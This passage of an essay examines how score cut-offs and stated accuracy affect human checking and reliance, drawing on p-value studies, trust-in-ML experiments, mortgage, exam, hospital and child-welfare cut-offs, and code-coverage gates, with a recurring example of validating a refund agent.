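Statistical training did not protect people from the mistake and may have encouraged it. *A weapon of math destruction* (2017), a post on a linguistics blog, quotes McShane and Gal's finding that undergraduates without such training were less likely to make these errors. Undergraduates differ from journal authors in many other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled test of training. But it fits the idea that people learn to treat the threshold as a real divide. In *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem* (2017), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin blame "deterministic thinking", a habit of demanding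 more certainty than the data can supply. If they are right, people would keep this habit even if another number replaced the p-value.

The main published objection, from Laber and Shedden (2017) in a comment also titled *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, is that respondents may have read an unstated meaning into an ambiguous question. An expert who sees a p-value may assume that the questioner wants to know whether the difference is real. McShane and Gal had answered a similar criticism in 2016. They wrote that if researchers had looked past the plain question because it was too easy, the question those researchers answered instead, whether 0.27 counts as significant, was just as easy. They also thought that the criticism partly conceded their point, because if a p-value leads experts to answer a different question, it has changed how they read the data.

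The reply is stronger for some questions than for others. A respondent can easily misread a request to describe data, but it is harder to see what other question a patient who wants to recover might be answering. Since the effect shrank when researchers had to choose, misreading may explain part of the larger effect on descriptions. At least one reader did misread the drug question. In the comments under a blog post on the 2017 paper, he insisted that he would be indifferent between the drugs because he knew nothing of their side effects or prices, then admitted that he had stopped reading before the words about recovery.

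McShane, Gal and colleagues (2019), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, also object to using the significance threshold as a first hurdle that a result must clear before anyone considers the other evidence. The refund company's 60 percent gate works the same way. If an agent scores 58 percent because of one easily repaired fault, it's possible that nobody will look closely enough to find it. Journals can also demand p-values. An ecologist who commented on Cabreros's article had a paper returned partly because reviewers wanted them and it gave only confidence intervals.

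### How far people follow a stated accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) measured how a system's validation score changes people's willingness to take its advice. They recruited 1,994 people online and asked each to predict, for 40 real speed dates, whether one dater wanted to see the other again. For each date, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer.

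Four groups of people read that the model had been 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate on a large set of earlier cases, and a fifth group got no figure. All five groups saw the same 40 predictions. To avoid deception, the researchers had built four simple models that had those accuracies on 500 test cases but made the same predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment. After 20 dates, each person learned how accurate they and the model had been so far. For every group, the model had been right on 16 of the 20, or 80 percent.

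The most informative measure is the switch fraction. If someone first disagrees with the model on six dates and adopts its answer on three of them, the switch fraction is 0.5. Stated accuracy explained 6.1 percent of the variation in this measure among participants before the feedback and 1.4 percent afterward, when the effect was still statistically significant. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

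Before the feedback, people fell into two groups. Those who had read 90 or 95 percent followed the model more often than those who had read 60 or 70 percent or no figure. This doesn't show that people have a pass mark of their own somewhere near 80. The gap between 70 and 90 is 20 points, while the other gaps are 10 and 5, so a steady rise in trust would also produce its clearest difference between 70 and 90. Finding a jump would require testing several figures in that range.

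A jump wouldn't have to be a mistake either, because the best policy is to switch every time if the model is more accurate than oneself and never if it is less accurate. If a person is right 60 percent of the time without help and makes mistakes independently of the model, a 70 percent accurate model is right in 61 percent of their disagreements and a 95 percent accurate model in 93 percent. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, no group switched in more than about 60 percent of disagreements before the feedback, so people who believed the 95 percent figure were probably following the model too little.

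Participants may then have given the feedback too much weight. Someone who knew that the 60 percent came from 500 cases could add 16 correct answers out of 20 to the original 300 and get 60.8 percent, so the 20 new cases should hardly have changed their view. However, participants read only that the data set was large, and they had some reason to give more weight to results from the task in front of them, since a model can do worse in use than on its test.

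Two further experiments changed how well the model performed in the first half. In the second experiment, with 757 new participants, a stated accuracy of 60 or 90 percent still affected how often people followed the model when it had just been right every time. When it had been right only 55 percent of the time, the effect was too small to detect. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracies were further apart, at 50 and 90 percent, and they had an effect even after the poor performance. The accuracy people observed in this experiment also affected their trust, whatever figure they had read.

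In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found signs that people compared the model's observed accuracy with their own and trusted the model more if it had done better, unless its observed accuracy was far below the stated figure. The refund company's managers decide on a release before the agent has dealt with any customers, so they see its suite score but have no record of its accuracy in use. In these experiments, a stated figure had the most influence at that stage.

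A score for the whole system can also affect people more than information about a single case. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the same dating task but added a confidence score to every prediction. Higher confidence made people think the model was more likely to be right but had no reliable effect on how often they followed it. The model's stated and observed accuracy affected both. This may be a problem for companies that rely on confidence scores to direct reviewers to doubtful cases. However, the experiment compared generally confident models with less confident ones, and Rechkemmer and Yin cite earlier work in which people trusted a model more on its more confident predictions.

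### Reliance in newer experiments

Newer studies generally support the finding that accuracy figures affect reliance. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) concludes from earlier work that accuracy information can increase reliance and expressions of uncertainty can reduce it. It also cites evidence that people who use language models to look things up notice inconsistent answers more readily than incorrect ones. People could therefore trust an agent too much if it makes the same mistake every time.

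People often ignore advice that would help them, even when they know its source has a good score. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been about 76 percent accurate in the past. They answered 37.0 percent of questions correctly without help and 49.8 percent after seeing the system's answers. If the system was equally accurate on these questions, they improved only about a third as much as they would have by always following it. When explanations were added, accuracy was 48.8 percent, although people became more confident. The reported test statistics imply a sample of only about 27, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Everyone also saw the same accuracy figure, so the experiment doesn't show how a different one would have affected their decisions.

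*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study by Yu and colleagues in which people's trust in a system rose over a series of trials if it was at least 70 percent accurate and fell if it was less accurate. The turning point may only be the accuracy at which the system did better than the people using it. If so, it would change with the difficulty of the task and the skill of the staff, and a company could not use 70 percent as a general pass mark.

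A system's confidence can also make people resist its judgments. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether ten statements were truthful or deceptive, with help from a system that classified each one. The system was right either 54 or 89 percent of the time, and the researchers varied its expressed confidence over five levels. According to the title, people wrongly rejected confident accusations. A manager might likewise accept "passed" without question and argue with "suspected fraud", even if the two verdicts came from equally accurate checks.

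### Failing to look and deferring after looking

Automation bias covers two failures that need different remedies. A reviewer may see that the agent scored 82 percent and not open the transcripts, or she may read a transcript, suspect that the agent paid the wrong customer, and approve the payment because the system has a good record. The chance that she stops a wrong payment is

chance of looking × chance of noticing the mistake × chance of acting on it.

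Suppose she notices every mistake in the transcripts she reads. If she reads half of them and always acts on what she finds, she stops 50 percent of wrong payments. She also stops 50 percent if she reads all of them but defers to the system half the time. Requiring her to read every transcript would solve the problem only in the first case. Recording her own verdict before she sees the agent's score might help in the second case, but it wouldn't help with the transcripts she leaves unread in the first.

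Most of the experiments described above can detect only deference. Yin and colleagues had people make a prediction before they saw the model's, so everyone had to think about the case. A manager with a validation report usually sees the score first and can decide not to look further. Yin and colleagues' results therefore don't show how much a high score reduces checking, and they could underestimate its total effect on release decisions.

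*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports how often people accepted an assistant's wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they rejected its correct advice (under-reliance). On one task, the over-reliance rate was 34.8 percent for users who had to report their trust in the assistant and 37.2 percent for those who did not. The under-reliance rates were higher, at 40.7 and 42.0 percent. Experience did not obviously reduce over-reliance. The rate was 30.1 percent among people who regularly used AI to check facts and 29.9 percent among those who had used it only occasionally.

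Automation bias is therefore only part of the problem, and a warning that makes people more suspicious in general could lead them to reject more of the agent's right answers. The company needs reviewers to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a single score for the whole agent doesn't help them do that because it is the same for every transcript.

People also miss checks when no machine has advised them. The bankers, for example, forgot to check whether spreadsheet values came from formulas. To show that a pass label makes people miss a check, researchers would have to compare how often people miss it with and without the label. Software teams offer some evidence from practice, because they discuss changes less in code review after they adopt automated checks, but the checks may also have removed the need for some comments.

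### What a label can save

Labels have advantages. Fisher and Keil suspect that sorting evidence into two groups is a shortcut that lets people process a lot of information quickly. Anyone who has to review 30 agents in a week needs a shortcut like this.

Suppose staff have 60 hours to review 30 agents. Four of the agents contain a serious fault, and each two hours spent on a faulty agent gives a 40 percent chance of finding it. If staff spend two hours on every agent, they find 1.6 faults on average. If they rely on a pass label to clear 20 agents, they can spend six hours on each of the other ten, which raises the chance of finding a fault there to

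1 − 0.6³ = 0.78.

If three of the four faults are in those ten agents, staff find 2.4 on average, 50 percent more than before. If the label is uninformative, those ten agents, a third of the total, contain only a third of the faults, and staff find 1.0 on average. In this example, labels help if the ten agents without a pass contain more than about half of the faults. A company could check this by fully reviewing a random sample of the agents that passed.

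Labels can also make decisions more consistent. Suppose one manager privately requires 76 percent and another 84, and that agents' scores are spread evenly from 70 to 90. They will disagree about 40 percent of the agents. A common line at 80 removes this disagreement, which is fairer to the people who built the agents and makes the decisions easier to explain, but it doesn't make the decisions more accurate. Both managers will now release an agent that reached 82 by luck, whereas before, their disagreement might have prompted someone to take another look.

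These examples show how labels could help, but their figures are invented. The experiments described here measured people's judgments and reliance, so how much time a pass label saves and how far it brings reviewers into agreement remain open questions. Landis and Koch hoped that shared words would make descriptions more consistent, which is plausible but needs the same kind of test.

### Separating the label from the score

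The experiments so far varied p-values, stated accuracy and expressed confidence. None compared a pass with a fail on the same validation report. A direct test would keep the score fixed and randomise the cut-off. Every manager would receive a report on the same agent with a score of 79 percent, but the pass mark would be 75 for one group and 85 for another, so the first group would see a pass and the second a fail. A third group could see the score with no pass mark.

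Managers would then decide for themselves whether to release the agent, send it for review or hold it back, because requiring them to follow the company's rule would show only that they could read the rule. The researchers should also plant known mistakes in the transcripts and count how many transcripts each manager opened. A manager who opened fewer transcripts after a pass would have failed to look. One who opened a faulty transcript and still released the agent might have missed the mistake, or noticed it and deferred to the pass. Asking managers to mark any mistakes they saw would show which had happened.

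If 60 percent of managers who saw a fail asked for a review and 45 percent of those who saw a pass did, such an experiment would need about 170 managers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 level. To detect a difference of 5 points, it would need about 1,500 in each group.

A manager who sees a pass mark of 75 may also assume that experts judged this score good enough, and relying on their judgment would be sensible if they had studied the matter. Telling participants that the company chose its mark by convention would reduce this effect. Comparing results with and without that statement would show how much of a label's influence comes from the authority people attribute to it.

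Until someone runs such a test, the existing experiments justify only modest predictions. A higher stated score will probably make people rely more on an agent they haven't yet seen at work, and people who use a cut-off every day will probably exaggerate the difference between results on either side of it. The experiments don't give a good estimate of how much a pass label reduces checking when a wrong release would cost the company money. Participants in the accuracy experiments were mostly members of the public who earned a few dollars, and the researchers in the p-value experiments were not treating patients. Lenders who screen applicants at a credit-score cut-off and child-welfare staff who can override a risk score make decisions with much more at stake, but outside researchers seldom control what they see.

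## Natural experiments at real cut-offs

Lenders, teachers, emergency doctors and child-welfare staff use cut-offs that matter a great deal to other people, and few of them would let a researcher move one at random. Researchers can instead compare the records on either side of an existing cut-off. This is a natural experiment because a rule made for another purpose sorted the cases.

### Two ways to measure the effect of a line

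Suppose a lender treats applicants differently once their credit score reaches 620. People who score 619 and 620 are nearly alike, so they should repay their loans at nearly the same rate. If defaults change smoothly with the score everywhere else but jump at 620, something that happens at the line probably causes the jump. This method is called regression discontinuity. Researchers fit one curve to the cases below the line and another to those above it, and measure the gap where the curves meet the line:

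Y = α + βT + f(S) + T·g(S) + ε.

Here Y is the outcome, S is the distance of the score from the line, and T is 1 at or above the line and 0 below it. The smooth curves f and g are zero at the line, ε is random error, and β is the jump.

The method works only if people cannot choose their side of the line. If determined applicants could raise their scores from 619 to 620, the two groups would differ in determination as well as in treatment. β measures the combined effect of everything that changes at the line, which may include more than the treatment. The result also applies only near the line, so a jump at 620 is weak evidence about borrowers who score 750.

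Researchers use bunching analysis when people do move cases across the line. They fit a smooth curve to the number of cases at scores well away from the line, extend it across the affected range, and compare it with the actual numbers. For example, on an exam with a pass mark of 65, the curve might predict 100 pupils at each mark from 60 to 64 when there are only 60 at each. If there are also 200 more pupils than predicted at 65 or just above, then 40 percent of those who would have narrowly failed were probably moved across the line. The count alone does not show whether those pupils learned more or their teachers changed the marks.

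### Borrowers who score 619 and 620

American lenders use the FICO score, a summary of a person's credit history, to judge how likely a borrower is to miss payments. Most people score between 500 and 800, and a higher score means less risk. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2007; journal version 2010), Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues used the score to study the mortgage boom before the financial crisis. They had data on more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006, all securitised, meaning the lenders had sold them to be bundled into securities for investors.

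They argued that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with scores of at least 620. A lender who expects to sell a loan loses less if the borrower defaults, and so has less reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure. Investors never see that kind of information and buy based on the score and the terms of the loan.

Among loans with little proof of the borrower's income, there were on average about 110 percent more just above a score of 620 than just below it. The number of Americans with each score changes smoothly around 620, so the jump came from what happened to applications. The loans just above the line defaulted 10 to 25 percent more often within two years, although they should have been very slightly safer. About 5 percent of such loans defaulted overall, so the difference was 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Interest rates and loan size relative to house price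 were practically the same on both sides.

For loans with full proof of income and assets, the cut-off was 600. The number of loans also roughly doubled at that score, but defaults did not jump. Keys and colleagues concluded that lighter checking did little harm when the documents already contained most of what a lender could discover.

Keys and colleagues also looked at Georgia and New Jersey, where laws against predatory lending briefly made investors wary of local mortgages. While the laws were in force, the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank by about 95 percent, and it returned soon after the states relaxed them. Borrowers just above 620 defaulted less than those just below while the laws were in force, though the two groups defaulted at similar rates at other times. The researchers took this change as evidence that lenders had checked borrowers above 620 less carefully because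 their loans were easy to sell.

### What else changed at 620

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, a 2011 working paper, argued that lenders had another reason to change their behaviour at 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy huge numbers of mortgages, had told them to. In 1995 Freddie Mac asked lenders for a basic review of borrowers above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. The companies' software used the same cut-offs. It was more likely to automatically approve an applicant at 620 than one at 619. Approval usually ended the review, while a referral could send the application to an employee for a full examination.

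These were rules about how closely to look. Neither company refused to buy loans below 620. Bubb and Kaufman used a simple model to show why even a lender who keeps all its loans might want such a rule. Let x be the share of borrowers with a given score who would repay, c the cost of investigating one of them as a fraction of the loan, and s the chance that an investigation exposes someone who would default. If defaulters repay nothing, investigating saves (1 − x)s on average, so it is worthwhile as long as

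x < 1 − c/s.

If an investigation costs 2 percent of the loan and identifies a quarter of future defaulters, the lender should investigate applicants whose chance of repaying, x, is below 92 percent. Just below that cut-off, about 8 applicants in 100 would default. The lender identifies 2 of them and lends to the other 98, of whom 6 (6.1 percent) default. Just above the cut-off, the lender doesn't investigate, and about 8 percent default. The slightly better applicants therefore have the higher default rate, even though the lender has not been careless or sold any loans.

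Bubb and Kaufman then used data that included the loans lenders had kept, so they could check whether the share of loans sold changed at the cut-off. The table gives their estimates for loans made from 2003 to 2007. "Standard" loans were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, and "jumbo" loans were too large.

| Loans and line | Jump in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|
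| Standard, at 620 | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Standard, at 660 | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Jumbo, at 620 | +3.4 points | +2.0 points |
| Jumbo, at 660 | +3.2 points | not significant |

Bubb and Kaufman found that defaults jumped at every cut-off, but the share of loans sold hardly changed. They also disputed the evidence from laws in Georgia and New Jersey. They found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold, and the laws were meant to reduce defaults directly, for example by requiring lenders of certain loans to have good reason to think the borrower could pay.

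The original team replied that this analysis had diluted the effect by mixing two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one supplying private investors. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data that included loans held by banks. They argued that securitisation had affected the screening of subprime loans with little documentation, through both the share sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, since both kinds of buyer had owned 18 percent of the standard loans in their sample at different times. They found only minor differences in selling times.

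They also objected to studying only the loans with little documentation. Lenders decide how much documentation to demand as part of checking a borrower, and the share of loans with little documentation jumps at 620 and 660. A study limited to those loans therefore compares groups that lenders have already treated differently.

Bubb and Kaufman make the stronger case about what caused the jump. The letters to lenders show that something other than ease of sale changed at 620, which undermines a method that needs everything else to stay the same. Securitisation may still have made matters worse in the market that Keys and colleagues studied, but the jump at 620 cannot show by how much.

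Both teams do think that lenders checked people less carefully just above the line, and that more of those people defaulted as a result. This finding is the most relevant to the refund company because its reviewer could respond to a score in the same way. The evidence of lighter checking is indirect, since neither team watched loan officers at work. The jump in poorly documented loans is the closest to direct evidence. The extra defaults don't prove that the line was a mistake, because in Bubb and Kaufman's model they cost the lender less than the checks would have.

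### Teachers who marked their own pupils' exams

New York's high-school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, had important cut-offs at 55 and 65, and schools marked their own pupils' papers. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) found that teachers systematically raised scores that fell just below these cut-offs, so scores bunched just above them. In a 2016 version of the paper, Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated about 40 percent of the scores near the cut-offs.

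Teachers had chosen whose scores to lift over a pass mark, and among pupils close to the line they were more likely to help the high achievers. Pupils who scored 65 would therefore have done better later than pupils who scored 64 even if passing had made no difference, so comparing the two groups would not show the effect of passing. Dee and colleagues instead used a series of reforms that ended the manipulation. After the reforms, pupils whom teachers would once have lifted over the line stayed below it, so changes in the later outcomes of pupils near the line indicate the effect of being lifted.

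An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by roughly 10 points. Dee and colleagues think the extra marks helped weaker pupils who might otherwise have dropped out, and hurt stronger ones who would have learned the introductory material properly if they had failed and had to repeat it.

Low achievers gained more in total because many more of them scored near a cut-off, even though high achievers near a cut-off were more likely to get help. Dee and colleagues also estimated in 2016 that the gap in graduation rates between black and white pupils would have been about 5 percent larger without the manipulation. This is a relative increase, so a gap of 20 percentage points, for example, would have been 21.

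So the scores had become less informative, as Goodhart's law predicts, though many pupils were better off. A college that treated 65 as proof of competence would have been wrong about some applicants. But the exam also determined who got a diploma, and for a pupil close to dropping out, the diploma may have mattered more than an accurate mark.

*The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York*, a summary from the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, says the tampering appeared to end soon after a move to centralised grading. It also reports a suggestion that lenient marking had become a cultural norm, which spared pupils from retaking exams or losing the chance of a better diploma. If so, teachers, who knew the pupils and could see who was two marks short, did not need a bonus or a threat to change marks.

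An engineer who grades her own agent's transcripts is in a similar position, especially when a partial pass could reasonably count as a full one. Having someone outside the team grade the transcripts would remove much of the temptation, but it would not stop the team from training the agent on the 50 cases.

### Patients who had waited nearly four hours

In 2004 England introduced a target for hospital emergency departments. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of patients within four hours of arrival, which the government later lowered to 95 percent. Managers who missed the target could lose their jobs. The target combines a cut-off for each patient with a cut-off for the hospital, much as a benchmark can set a pass mark for each task and a release rule can set one for the total. A patient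 who has waited four hours and five minutes already counts as a failure, and waiting another hour doesn't change the hospital's result.

Hospitals could game the target by admitting patients who didn't need a bed, because admission to a ward ended the measured wait. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used bunching methods to estimate how waits would have been distributed without the target. They found that the target shortened the waits of affected patients by 21 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, leading doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them, but mortality among the affected patients fell by 14 percent.

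Comparing patients who left after 3 hours 55 minutes with those who left after 4 hours 5 minutes would not reveal such a benefit, because doctors decide whom to hurry and the patients still there after four hours may have the most complicated problems. A bunching analysis can avoid this by looking at everyone in the range of waits that the target affects. Moving a patient across the four-hour mark changes the average on each side, but changes the average for the whole range only if the patient's own outcome changes. If the average predicted from unaffected waits is sound, any difference between it and the actual average reflects what the target did to patients.

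That still leaves open whether shorter waits or the extra admissions saved lives. If it was the admissions, the target worked by accident, and a rule about admissions would have been better. Gruber and colleagues compared patients of different severity and hospitals at different levels of crowding, and their results suggested that shorter waits were the better explanation. The comparison is useful because a target need not change waits and admissions in the same proportion everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waits fell by 30 minutes in one group of patients and admissions barely rose, while waits fell by 10 minutes in another and admissions rose sharply. If deaths fell mainly in the first group, that would favour shorter waits as the explanation.

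This part of the evidence is weaker than the main result. It is not causal, according to a summary on the economics site VoxEU, because groups that differ in severity or crowding also differ in other ways. Some separate findings are consistent with it. The Independent reported that the target particularly helped patients with conditions such as sepsis and stroke, for which delay is dangerous. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, cites one study of Canadian records and another of two years of complete English data, both of which linked long waits to more deaths. But sicker patients may also wait longer for a bed, so these links alone don't show that the waits caused the deaths.

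*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary by the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, puts the effect at about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. It reports that mortality within a year of the visit fell from 9 to 8.7 percent. That is a relative fall of only about 3 percent, so the 14 percent must refer to another measure, probably deaths over a shorter period. Each additional year of life in full health cost between £20,000 and £30,000, about what the health service routinely pays for new treatments.

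Bunching appeared in both New York's schools and England's hospitals, but it meant different things. A teacher could move a pupil over the line by changing the mark. A hospital could admit people needlessly, but otherwise it had to finish with patients sooner, which is most of good care for someone with sepsis. When refund agents bunch at 40 passes, the company needs to find out which kind of bunching it has. An engineer who got from 37 to 40 by teaching the agent to check order numbers has improved the agent, much as the hospitals improved care by treating patients sooner. One who wrote special instructions for three of the cases has only raised the score, as the teachers did, but without the benefit that the teachers' changes had for pupils.

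### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded to scores that had been changed by a fault, rather than by people as in the hospital and school studies. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Since August 2016, they have had a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records by a statistical model, for how likely the children are to be removed from home or reported again. If any child scored 18 or more for removal from home, the system marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

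The county later discovered that the system had misread some records, for instance returning a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown. Their data covered 11,802 reports, from January 2015 to December 2017, on which workers were free to decide.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
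| All reports, before and after the tool | about 45% |
| Correct score called for the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score called for the label, after the tool | 71% |
| Workers saw the label | 66% |
| Workers saw the label by mistake | 57% |

Even with the label on the screen and a supervisor to persuade, the staff closed about a third of the cases, and 43 percent when the label was wrong. They clearly did not just obey the label. Most wrongly labelled families were still investigated, though some probably would have been anyway, since a family whose correct score was 17 is hardly low-risk.

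Scores that were too low made more of a difference. Among cases shown with a score from 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Visits to the families tended to support these choices. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. That may be the better way to err in child welfare, where a missed case can end in a death.

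De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people who are free to disagree with a faulty score can reduce the harm it does. But the pattern doesn't prove that workers noticed the faults. The correct score summarises records that workers could read for themselves, so a worker who ignored the score on the screen and decided from the records would also have investigated more of the cases with a high correct score.

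Workers cannot all have ignored the score, because their decisions followed it more closely after the tool was introduced. But the rise from 58 to 71 percent is hard to explain, because among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low. Large errors were uncommon, so this comparison may have missed a real effect of the score. Or workers may have begun to read the records more carefully once they knew that a model was also using them.

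The study also cannot isolate the effect of the mandatory label. That would require a regression discontinuity at 18, comparing cases at 17 with cases at 18. Even then, β would combine the effect of the word "mandatory" with the effect of the inconvenience of asking a supervisor.

Several features of the county's system probably helped. Workers heard the call and could still open the original records, which contained the missing history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who started later would do as well. The refund company has the same reason to worry. Its first reviewers will be staff who used to handle refunds by hand and know what an odd request looks like. In five years, most of its reviewers may have learned the job by reading an agent's transcripts with a score at the top.

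### Borrowers, pupils and patients compared with systems

These cut-offs sorted loans, pupils, patients and families, whereas a validation suite sorts systems. An undeserved pass can improve a pupil's life, but an agent gains nothing from being released, and its mistakes harm customers. The refund company's case therefore has no equivalent of the gain in graduation rates, so inflated suite scores are harder to excuse than inflated exam marks.

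The mortgage lenders offer a closer parallel if the company buys its agent from a vendor who is paid on release. Like a lender who sells a loan, such a vendor has already been paid when things go wrong. After the financial crisis, American law required lenders or the firms that securitised their loans to keep 5 percent of the risk. The refund company could similarly hold back part of the vendor's fee until the agent had worked for six months. The case for this rests on ordinary reasoning about incentives, and the jump in defaults at 620 adds little support given Bubb and Kaufman's findings.

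These methods are harder to apply to validation suites. Keys and colleagues had data on a million loans, whereas a company that tests 30 agents a year may have two that scored 39 and three that scored 40. The agents on either side of the cut-off may also differ. A borrower needs months to improve a credit score, but an engineer can rerun a suite in an afternoon, so the agents at 40 will include more whose engineers kept rerunning it.

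A large buyer could still look for bunching. If nobody reacts to the pass mark, about as many agents should score 40 as 39. In that case, the probability that 15 or more out of 20 agents with these scores got 40 is about 2 percent. A buyer that found such a split could run all 20 on fresh cases. If the agents that had scored 40 did worse than those that had scored 39, as the borrowers at 620 did worse than those at 619, the buyer would have good reason to suspect the scores.

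Regression discontinuity is more promising for individual refunds, of which the company has thousands. Suppose it sends refunds to a reviewer when the agent's stated confidence is below 0.90, pays the rest automatically, and later audits a sample from just above and just below that cut-off. If 4 percent of the payments just above 0.90 were wrong but only 1.5 percent of those just below, review is stopping roughly 60 percent of the mistakes near the cut-off. The company would need to audit about 670 refunds on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. It could then replace the assumed share of mistakes a reviewer catches in the earlier cost calculation with a measured one.

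The estimate would be invalid if the agent's developers had tuned its confidence to keep awkward cases away from the reviewers, or if the company also applied another rule at 0.90, such as a limit on the amount paid. It would also apply only to cases near the cut-off. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the mistakes at 0.90 might catch nearly all of them at 0.50, where the agent is unsure, or hardly any if nobody understands those requests.

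## Coverage gates in software teams

The refund company's agent depends on ordinary software that looks up orders and moves money. Engineers test that software with small programs that call it and check its output against the correct answer. Software teams have long set pass marks for this kind of testing too, and 80 percent is a familiar one.

The pass mark applies to code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. This differs from the share of tests passed, since a program can pass every test with only 20 percent coverage. A coverage gate is therefore a direct check on the tests but only an indirect check on the program.

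### What coverage counts

Suppose the company pays refunds up to and including the 30th day after a purchase. An engineer writes a function for this rule and a test for the function:

```python
def refund(amount, days):
    if days <= 30:
        return amount
    return 0

def test_refund():
    refund(50, 10)
    refund(50, 40)
```

The test calls the function once for each outcome, so every line of the function runs and coverage is 100 percent. But the test ignores the answers. If the engineer had swapped the two return values, so that only late customers got their money, it would still pass. It can detect nothing except a crash. Two checks make it a real test:

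```python
    assert refund(50, 10) == 50
    assert refund(50, 40) == 0
```

Coverage stays at 100 percent. Even the better test doesn't check day 30, so it would miss a program that stopped paying on day 29.

Coverage limits what tests can find, since they cannot expose a mistake in a line they never run. A low figure is therefore more informative than a high one. If faults are spread evenly through the code, a suite with 30 percent coverage can find at most 30 percent of them, while one with 80 percent coverage can find anywhere from none to 80 percent.

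### Google's bands and Sonar's gate

In 2020 guidance on Google's testing blog, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender call 60 percent coverage "acceptable", 75 percent "commendable" and 90 percent "exemplary", but do not explain how Google arrived at those numbers. They oppose a company-wide requirement because the right level depends on how much harm a failure would do, how often the code changes and how long it will stay in use. They would rather see a team go from 30 to 70 percent than from 90 to 95.

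Yet they want each team to choose its own coverage gate for deployment and stick to it. They warn that engineers may treat a target as a checkbox and stop once they reach it, even where more testing would be wise. The refund agent's engineer has the same reason to stop at 40 passes.

A team can set a fixed minimum for coverage or forbid any fall from the previous version, but either rule can block a good change. For example, tests might run 800 of a program's 1,000 lines, which is 80 percent coverage. If an engineer deletes 200 of the tested lines because the program no longer needs them, coverage falls to 600 of 800 lines, or 75 percent. An 80 percent minimum and a ban on decreases would both block this clean-up, even though it added no untested code.

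Arguelles and colleagues put more weight on looking at the uncovered lines, preferably during code review. Ivanković described an early version of this practice in 2014. Google's review tool coloured the lines that tests had missed. In an initial analysis, showing this information raised coverage by 10 percent, averaged across all changes. Teams chose whether to take part, so there was no gate.

Ivanković's data came from more than 650 projects. The median project had 78 percent coverage, so an 80 percent minimum for whole projects would have stopped more than half of them. Total coverage was 56.6 percent for C++ and 84.2 percent for Python, a difference he attributed partly to how precisely the tools could measure each language. When readers asked whether coverage was related to defects, someone apparently from the team replied that it had found no correlation so far. Six years later, Arguelles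 and colleagues still considered it an open question whether coverage alone reduces defects, though they thought working on coverage improved a team's habits.

Google's testing blog had also carried a post in 2010 called "Code coverage goal: 80% and no less!" It sounds like a rule, but the post is a fable about a master who answers people according to their experience. One reader summed up the moral as "It depends". Another objected that only 100 percent would do, because people short of time "will cover getters and setters and leave the tasty stuff". (Getters and setters are trivial pieces of code that read or store a value.)

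That reader had a point. If a change contains 80 trivial lines and 20 that decide whether to pay a customer, an engineer can reach 80 percent coverage without testing the payment decision. Arguelles and colleagues partly agree. They think a goal above 90 percent is seldom worthwhile for a whole project, but for each new change they consider 99 percent reasonable and 90 percent a good minimum.

SonarQube, a widely known program for inspecting code, has a default quality gate called "Sonar way". Sonar's *Introduction to quality gates* says this gate requires new code to have at least 80.0 percent coverage, no new issues, and a review of every new "security hotspot", a piece of code that might be unsafe. Sonar's *Quality gates*, from an older version of the documentation, gives the remaining condition as no more than 3.0 percent duplicated code. A company can assign other gates to its projects,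 but Sonar way applies if nobody chooses another.

Sonar limits the gate to new code so that teams don't spend all their effort repairing old code, but this means a project can pass for years with large untested areas. Suppose a project starts with 20,000 lines at 30 percent coverage and adds 12,000 lines in a year, each change at exactly 80 percent. Every change passes, but total coverage reaches only 49 percent, and 14,000 of the old lines remain untested. That may be a fair trade-off if nobody touches the old code, but it is a poor one if that code handles payments.

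### Breaking the program on purpose

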